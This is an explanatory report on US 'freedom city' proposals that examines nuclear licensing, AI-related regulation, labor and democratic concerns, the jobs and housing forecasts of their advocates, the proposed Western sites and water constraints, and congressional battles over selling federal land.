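A small modular reactor typically generates less than 300 megawatts, about a third as much as a conventional one, according to & the West, a Stanford University publication. Builders hope to assemble the parts in a factory and ship them to the site. Under ordinary law, a company that wanted to power a data center with one would need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which reviews safety and, under NEPA, environmental effects. The company would also have to deal with the state over matters such as water.

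Lutter would keep the NRC but limit its review to 12 to 18 months, with no NEPA study. He says that reviews of advanced designs can take more than ten years, but his source is an NRC document from 2003, which doesn't cover the designs companies are submitting now. He also reports that developers attribute 30–40% of their costs to licensing and the associated delays. That would be $0.9–1.2 billion of the $3 billion he assumes for each reactor.

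Part of Lutter's plan has since become national policy. In May 2025 Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, wherever the site is. A freedom city would now give a reactor developer less of an advantage than it would have when Lutter wrote.

Bell's board could set aside NEPA and the Clean Water Act, which limits what a plant may discharge into rivers, and the state could not object to anything inside the boundary. But the published lists also omit the Atomic Energy Act, which gives the NRC its licensing power. The omission is surprising because Richards quotes a selection criterion that favours proposals "driving innovation in nuclear and data centers". Perhaps Bell expected the NRC to stay, or perhaps the lists are incomplete. Based on the published lists, his draft would exempt a reactor from most environmental and state rules,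 but the reactor would still need a nuclear licence, the source of delay that developers complain about most.

### What the plans offer AI companies

The advocates mention AI mainly as an industry that needs electricity. Lutter told The Colorado Sun that regulation was making it hard to meet "the energy demands of AI", and his paper promises cheap, stable power for data centers and "AI clusters". The paper also proposes raising the research tax credit for AI, biotech, semiconductors and drones to 30%, from a current rate that he puts at 13–20%. The proposed sandboxes would include some for AI-based therapies, and Lutter suggests that San Francisco's Presidio could host AI companies.

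He does not name any AI safety rule to waive or adopt. Lutter and Mason do not name one in their Presidio article either, and press accounts of Bell's draft mention none.

An enclave might not free a developer from state AI laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Bell's draft would override state law within a city's boundaries, and Lutter and Mason wanted the Presidio to override "extreme" state and local restrictions on emerging technologies, which could include AI. But SB 53 regulates companies, so a developer with offices or customers elsewhere in California would probably still have to comply, even if it trained its models in a freedom city. A developer that did all its work inside the boundary would have a better argument for exemption, but no court has considered that argument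 yet.

### Self-government, workers and neighbours

Duran predicts "cities without democracy", where the owners have all the power. Max Woodworth, a geographer at Ohio State University, has said that the cities are meant to bypass the democratic process. He told Bloomberg Government that they were meant to get past the social and political barriers that developers face in existing cities, "for good and ill". Jodi Vittori of Georgetown University, writing in the journal *Survival* in 2025, described the cities as part of a wider attack on the government's ability to govern and compared them to corporate fiefdoms.

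Bell replies that freedom cities would be "small safely-contained experiments in governance" that help people "discover better ways to live together". Jeffrey Mason and Lutter compare them to Shenzhen, where Chinese officials tried market policies that the rest of the country later copied. Mason and Lutter propose that regulators and a governing board set the conditions for companies in the Presidio.

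Those conditions would make the city less lawless but not democratic. The Presidio's board consists of the Interior Secretary and six presidential appointees, and Shenzhen has little self-government. Duran overstates his case if residents would vote on city issues, as The Colorado Sun reported. But under Bell's draft they could not vote out the board, and their votes on local issues may have little effect if the developer runs the city.

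The labor objection is more concrete. Anselmi cites Pullman, Illinois, where the railway-car maker George Pullman cut wages by 25% in 1893 without lowering the rent on company houses, and a bloody strike followed. Pullman also paid workers in scrip, private money that they could spend only in his stores. Anselmi notes that scrip became illegal in 1938. The Fair Labor Standards Act banned it, and Bell's board could waive that law. With state wage laws gone too, a developer might be able to pay workers in its own currency. The published lists of waivable laws do not include the National Labor Relations Act, however, so workers would presumably keep the right to unionize and strike.

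Neighbours would have no vote in the city. Dwell cites concerns that a small reactor could affect health and safety well outside the boundary. Bell told Bloomberg Government that if pollution spread, the people at risk would have grounds to complain, but he did not say under which law. The Clean Water Act lets citizens sue polluters in federal court, but Bell's board could waive that law, and the neighbouring state would have no authority over the source of the pollution.

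## The promised jobs and homes, and the dispute over public land

Mark Lutter's paper for the Charter Cities Institute forecasts that ten freedom cities would attract $94–99 billion of investment in four years and create 768,000–783,000 jobs. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) has its own forecast, mostly about housing. Both forecasts depend on the government giving up land that many Westerners, including Republicans, want it to keep.

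### The jobs forecast

For most industries, Lutter assumes an amount of investment and multiplies it by the number of jobs that each $1 million supports:

| Sector | Assumption | Investment | Jobs per $1 million | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 25,000 homes per city at $200,000 each | $50 billion | 6 | 300,000 |
| Biotech | 60 companies at $50 million each | $3 billion | 4 | 12,000 |
| Drones | 250 companies at $20 million each | $5 billion | 3 | 15,000 |
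| Energy | 10 small reactors at $3 billion each, plus $1 billion of smaller projects | $31 billion | 5 | 155,000 |
| Other manufacturing and services | A placeholder | $5–10 billion | None given | 30,000–40,000 |
| Total | | $94–99 billion | | 512,000–522,000 |

He then adds 50% for jobs at suppliers and local businesses, which brings in another 256,000–261,000.

The last step counts some jobs twice. When Lutter works out the housing and energy figures, he labels them "direct and indirect", so they already include suppliers. In his summary the same 455,000 jobs reappear as direct jobs, and he adds 50% to them again. Applying the 50% only to the other sectors gives:

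- Housing and energy: 455,000
- Everything else: 57,000–67,000 × 1.5 = 85,500–100,500
- Total: 540,500–555,500

This is almost 30% below the published total. Lutter could fairly add the jobs supported by workers' and new residents' local spending, since counts of "indirect" jobs usually exclude them. He estimates 90,000–120,000 such jobs for housing, which would bring the total to about 630,000–676,000. He gives no equivalent figure for energy.

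Lutter also cites no source for his ratios and does not say how long the jobs last. Six jobs per $1 million is about $167,000 per job. If each job lasted all four years, that would be about $42,000 a year for wages, materials and everything else, which is too little to build houses. Ratios like these usually count job-years, meaning one person's work for one year. If all of Lutter's do, the corrected total is about 135,000–139,000 jobs at any one time, and most of the construction jobs would end when construction finished.

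Correcting the arithmetic doesn't change the $94–99 billion, because Lutter assumed that figure at the start. He does not estimate how a waiver or a tax credit would change a company's decision to invest, or subtract investment that would move from elsewhere in the country. He expects ten cities to attract about twice as much investment in four years as Opportunity Zones had attracted by 2020. Congress created those zones in 2017 to offer tax breaks for investing in poorer areas, and Lutter describes the roughly $48 billion they attracted as below initial hopes.

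The schedule is optimistic too. The reactors account for almost a third of the investment, and Lutter allows 12 to 18 months to license each one, so developers would have at most three years to build them. He also expects each city to complete 6,250 homes a year. *Freedom City Working Paper* (Gailes and Pinto, 2025), a later AEI study, assumes that a city would take 25 years to fill, at 4% of its homes a year. Across the study's 20 sites, this averages about 2,800 homes per city per year, less than half Lutter's rate.

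### Three million homes on federal land

The American Enterprise Institute presented its plan at an event on 20 March 2025. Its *Homesteading 2.0* (2025) page says that 3 million homes could be built in the West on 850 square miles of Bureau of Land Management land, or 0.3% of the agency's land.

Press accounts disagree about where the homes would go. Bloomberg Government reported that the 3 million would come first, by 2035, and that freedom cities would house millions more later in the century. But AEI's figure of 3 million covers the whole 850 square miles. National Mortgage Professional's *Plans to Build 3 Million New Houses* (2025) gives this division:

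- 1.5 million homes on 250 square miles in or within ten miles of existing cities, over 10 to 20 years
- 1.5 million homes on 600 square miles in 20 freedom cities, over 40 to 50 years

Thompson (2025), in *Freedom Cities are back!*, watched a video of the presentation and reports the same split, so Bloomberg Government's version is almost certainly wrong. The freedom cities would provide half the homes, many of them decades from now. They would average 75,000 homes each. (National Mortgage Professional also mentions 100,000 per city, but that would make 2 million.)

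Edward Pinto of AEI expects the land to bring the Treasury $100 billion over ten years. The 850 square miles are 544,000 acres, so the average price would be about $184,000 an acre. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a similar Senate plan to sell 0.25–0.5% of BLM land would raise about $6 billion by 2034, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Mandatory Disposal of Bureau of Land Management Land for Housing*. That is roughly $5,000–10,000 an acre, even though all of the land would have been within five miles of a town. Some sales might have come after 2034, but this could hardly explain why Pinto's average price is about 19 to 38 times as high.

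Pinto's price works out to about $33,000 per home, which makes it seem less strange. A buyer near Las Vegas might well pay that for a lot with a road and a water main, but a developer is unlikely to pay it for open desert and then wait decades to sell the last houses.

### The proposed sites

By September 2025, AEI had shortened the schedule for freedom cities to 25 years and chosen 20 sites, two in each of ten Western states. The sites cover 520 square miles and would hold nearly 1.4 million homes. Gailes and Pinto looked for gently sloping BLM land near a highway, an airport and a lake or river, then ranked the results by house prices, population and nearby jobs. Two sites near Bend, Oregon, came first. Others are near Las Vegas, Reno, Boise and St. George, Utah.

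The paper describes the 20 sites as being where people and jobs already are. This is true of Bend, where both sites have more than 60,000 jobs within ten miles, but one of the two sites near Billings, Montana, has 564 jobs within that distance. The sites near Grand Junction, Colorado, are the largest and would hold 380,000 homes between them, in a county of roughly 160,000 people. Some of these sites were probably chosen because the paper took the best two from every state, since there would have been no reason to include Billings in a purely national ranking.

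The Charter Cities Institute has a different list, which includes two cities on BLM land, one along Interstate 70 near the border of Utah and Colorado and another between Utah Lake and Eagle Mountain. It also suggests two sites on San Francisco Bay, the Presidio and a former naval air station in Alameda. Both are too small for the cities in Lutter's jobs forecast, which assumes that each would cover 20–50 square miles. The Presidio covers about 2.3 square miles and the Alameda site less than one.

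### Water, infrastructure and wages near Bend

Phil Chang, a commissioner in Deschutes County, which includes Bend, told Bloomberg Government that land was not the main obstacle to building homes there. He blamed a lack of infrastructure, the cost of providing it, expensive materials and a shortage of workers. He later told the Bend Source that the county already struggled to pay for infrastructure in new neighbourhoods, and that a new city would need "a massive infusion of infrastructure dollars".

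Gailes and Pinto would start an infrastructure fund with money from the land sales and let special districts issue bonds. They note that all 20 sites are within six miles of an existing municipality, which could provide some services at first. Their property tax estimates suggest that money would still be tight. They expect about $10 billion in the first ten years, by which time the cities would have 560,000 homes. That is about $18,000 per home, and it would have to pay for police and other services as well as infrastructure. The cities would therefore depend heavily on the land fund, which would be small if the land sold at prices close to the Congressional Budget Office's.

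Chang also doubted that more land would make homes affordable, because prices around Bend no longer had much to do with local wages. AEI replies that smaller lots make houses cheaper. Gailes and Pinto estimate that homes in a freedom city would cost 20% less than the area's median. The median home around Bend costs 7.48 times the median income, so a new home would still cost about six times the median income. The lower price would help some families, but the remaining gap between prices and incomes supports Chang's point about wages.

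Water is the hardest problem at many of the sites. Ben Gordon, who runs the conservation group Central Oregon LandWatch, told the Bend Source that the cities near Bend would presumably rely on groundwater from depleted aquifers. Gailes and Pinto require at least two square miles of lakes or rivers within ten miles of a site and conclude that "the question is less access than management". They recommend metering, higher prices for heavy users and recycling, and note that Clark County, Nevada, reuses about 99% of its indoor water. But a new city would also need the right to take water from a nearby river, and in much of the West other users already hold those rights.

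Pinto's main model for a freedom city was Teravalis, a planned community of 100,000 homes outside Phoenix. Thompson reports that Arizona had certified a 100-year water supply for only 8,500 of them. In 2023 the state stopped issuing new certificates for places on the edge of Phoenix that depend on groundwater. Teravalis already has its land and planning approvals, so waiving zoning or environmental review would not have secured water for the remaining homes.

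Gordon's group also found that 72% of the proposed area near Bend and Redmond had "wilderness characteristics", and that much of it overlapped with habitat for elk, mule deer and sage grouse. AEI had excluded parcels where conservation land made up 10% or more of the area. Both can be true because the BLM can record land as having wilderness characteristics without protecting it. Gordon also raised wildfire as a concern, and AEI did not screen for it. Headwaters Economics, a research group in Montana, found a high wildfire risk on more than half of the federal land near communities that need housing. It looked only at land within a quarter mile of towns, so its finding applies more to AEI's suburban homes than to the new cities.

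Patti Adair, a conservative commissioner in the same county, was more open to the idea. "I think it could work", she told Bloomberg Government in April 2025, though she worried about sage grouse. By June she opposed the separate Senate plan to sell public land, telling the Bend Bulletin that it would help only Trump's "wealthy friends" (*Plan to sell public lands sparks backlash in Central Oregon*, 2025). When the Bend Source asked her about freedom cities that month, she called them an "interesting idea" but did not take a clear position. Adair had helped run Trump's 2016 campaign in the region, so her opposition was a bad sign for the land sale's supporters.

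### Congress and the sale of public land

Republicans tried to sell federal land through the 2025 budget bill, which could pass the Senate with a simple majority. Representatives Mark Amodei of Nevada and Celeste Maloy of Utah added the first land-sale provision in the House. They said it covered 11,216 acres, but later analysis found it could approach 500,000, according to Inside Climate News' *How Did the Housing Crisis Revitalize Efforts by Western Republicans*. The provision was dropped from the House bill.

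Senator Mike Lee of Utah then proposed selling between 2.2 million and 3.3 million acres of BLM and Forest Service land in 11 Western states. The Wilderness Society's *250+ million acres of public lands eligible for sale in SENR bill* (2025) calculated how much land the government could choose from, and the total was about a hundred times what Lee wanted to sell. Nobody could tell which acres would be sold, so people across the West had reason to worry about land near them. Randi Spivak of the Center for Biological Diversity, another conservation group, had told Bloomberg Government in April that public opinion was "vastly against" a large sale.

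On 23 June the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, said Lee's plan should come out of the budget bill. Lee narrowed it to BLM land within five miles of a town. His committee answered critics by promising to exclude national parks, monuments and wilderness, to give states and local governments the first chance to buy, and to spend 10% of the proceeds on recreation and maintenance. It also said at least 99.5% of BLM land would stay public.

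Despite these concessions, Cliff Bentz, the Republican who represents eastern Oregon in the House, came out against Lee's plan on 25 June, though he supported some land sales. *Trump administration's four-year plan to shrink public land* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that several other Republicans threatened to vote against their party. Lee withdrew the proposal, and the bill became law in July without any land sales.

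Lee's proposal to sell public land did not directly test support for freedom cities. Arthur Gailes told the Bend Source that it was unclear whether a freedom city could use the land Lee wanted to sell. Lee's narrowed plan kept environmental reviews and required buyers to use the land for housing or community needs. It would have sold more land than AEI's 20 cities need, but it included no exemptions from labor or environmental law. Supporters of a freedom cities bill would have to win over the same Western Republicans and also persuade them to approve those exemptions.

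The 1976 land law, which Gailes and Pinto reprint, is less strict about large sales than Bloomberg Government suggests. For a tract of more than 2,500 acres, which includes all 20 sites, the Interior Department must notify Congress and wait 90 days, during which Congress can pass a resolution against the sale. The department would also have to show that it could not "prudently or feasibly" meet the same goal on other land. Opponents could challenge that claim in court, especially where private land is for sale nearby.

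The department's strategic plan of November 2026 names only states, local governments and tribes as buyers, which leaves out the private developers that freedom cities would rely on. Tim Sheehy, a Republican senator from Montana, responded that he would not allow "ONE ACRE" of his state's land to be sold. AEI's two sites near Billings cover about 36,000 acres.

Members of Congress have tried both to limit and to speed up sales of public land. In June 2026 a bipartisan group introduced a bill to keep land sales out of future budget bills (Cohen, 2026, *Bipartisan group in Congress pitches bill to block 'backdoor' public lands sales*). On 3 December the Senate passed a Nevada lands bill, without a recorded vote, that would set up a commission of four Western governors to find ways to speed up federal land sales. The commission would have three years to make recommendations, and the bill still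 had to go back to the House (D'Angelo, 2026, *Senate Quietly Passes Public Land Sell-Off Scheme*). The bill would also authorize the sale of about 1,600 acres near St. George, where AEI wants two freedom cities, the smaller of which would need more than 8,000 acres.

### Earlier planned towns

Historians Blei and Venit-Shelton argue in The Philadelphia Inquirer that such projects fail because political support runs out before the problem is solved. California's first farm colony, at Durham, had good soil, water and a railway on its 6,239 acres, but it went far over budget and the settlers had to borrow. Elwood Mead, the engineer in charge, falsified the accounts, and in 1920 the legislature approved $1 million to buy 8,400 acres for a second colony at Delhi. The soil there was sandy and needed years of investment. When crop prices fell in the early 1920s, the finances of both colonies collapsed.

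The federal greenbelt towns of the 1930s were better places to live. Greenbelt, Maryland, won praise for its curved streets and shared green spaces. But the three towns cost roughly $16,000 per home, far more than a private house. Builders and real estate groups lobbied against them until Congress cut off the money. The government later sold the towns to developers and residents' cooperatives, and they are now suburbs.

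Farm prices and public budgets would matter much less to a privately funded city, because its developer could lose investors' money without asking a legislature for more. Blei and Venit-Shelton reply that freedom cities would still need federal land, exemptions and lasting political protection. This is the stronger part of their argument, since Próspera also had private money and its worst setbacks came when Honduras repealed the law that allowed it.

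Gailes and Pinto draw the opposite lesson from towns built since the 1960s. In 1970 Congress began guaranteeing loans for new towns, and most of the thirteen it backed failed, including Soul City in North Carolina. Privately led towns such as Irvine, California, and Highlands Ranch, Colorado, lasted. But the division between public and private is less clean than they suggest, because Irvine got a state university campus, and The Woodlands in Texas, which they count as a success, was among the thirteen with federal guarantees. Most of the successful towns also grew up beside large cities that were short of homes, which supports the case for Las Vegas more than for Billings.

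None of these towns needed an exemption from federal drug, labor or environmental law. They also grew slowly. Highlands Ranch, begun in 1981, took roughly three decades to reach 100,000 residents. Lutter forecasts that each freedom city would build enough homes for about 60,000 people in four years.
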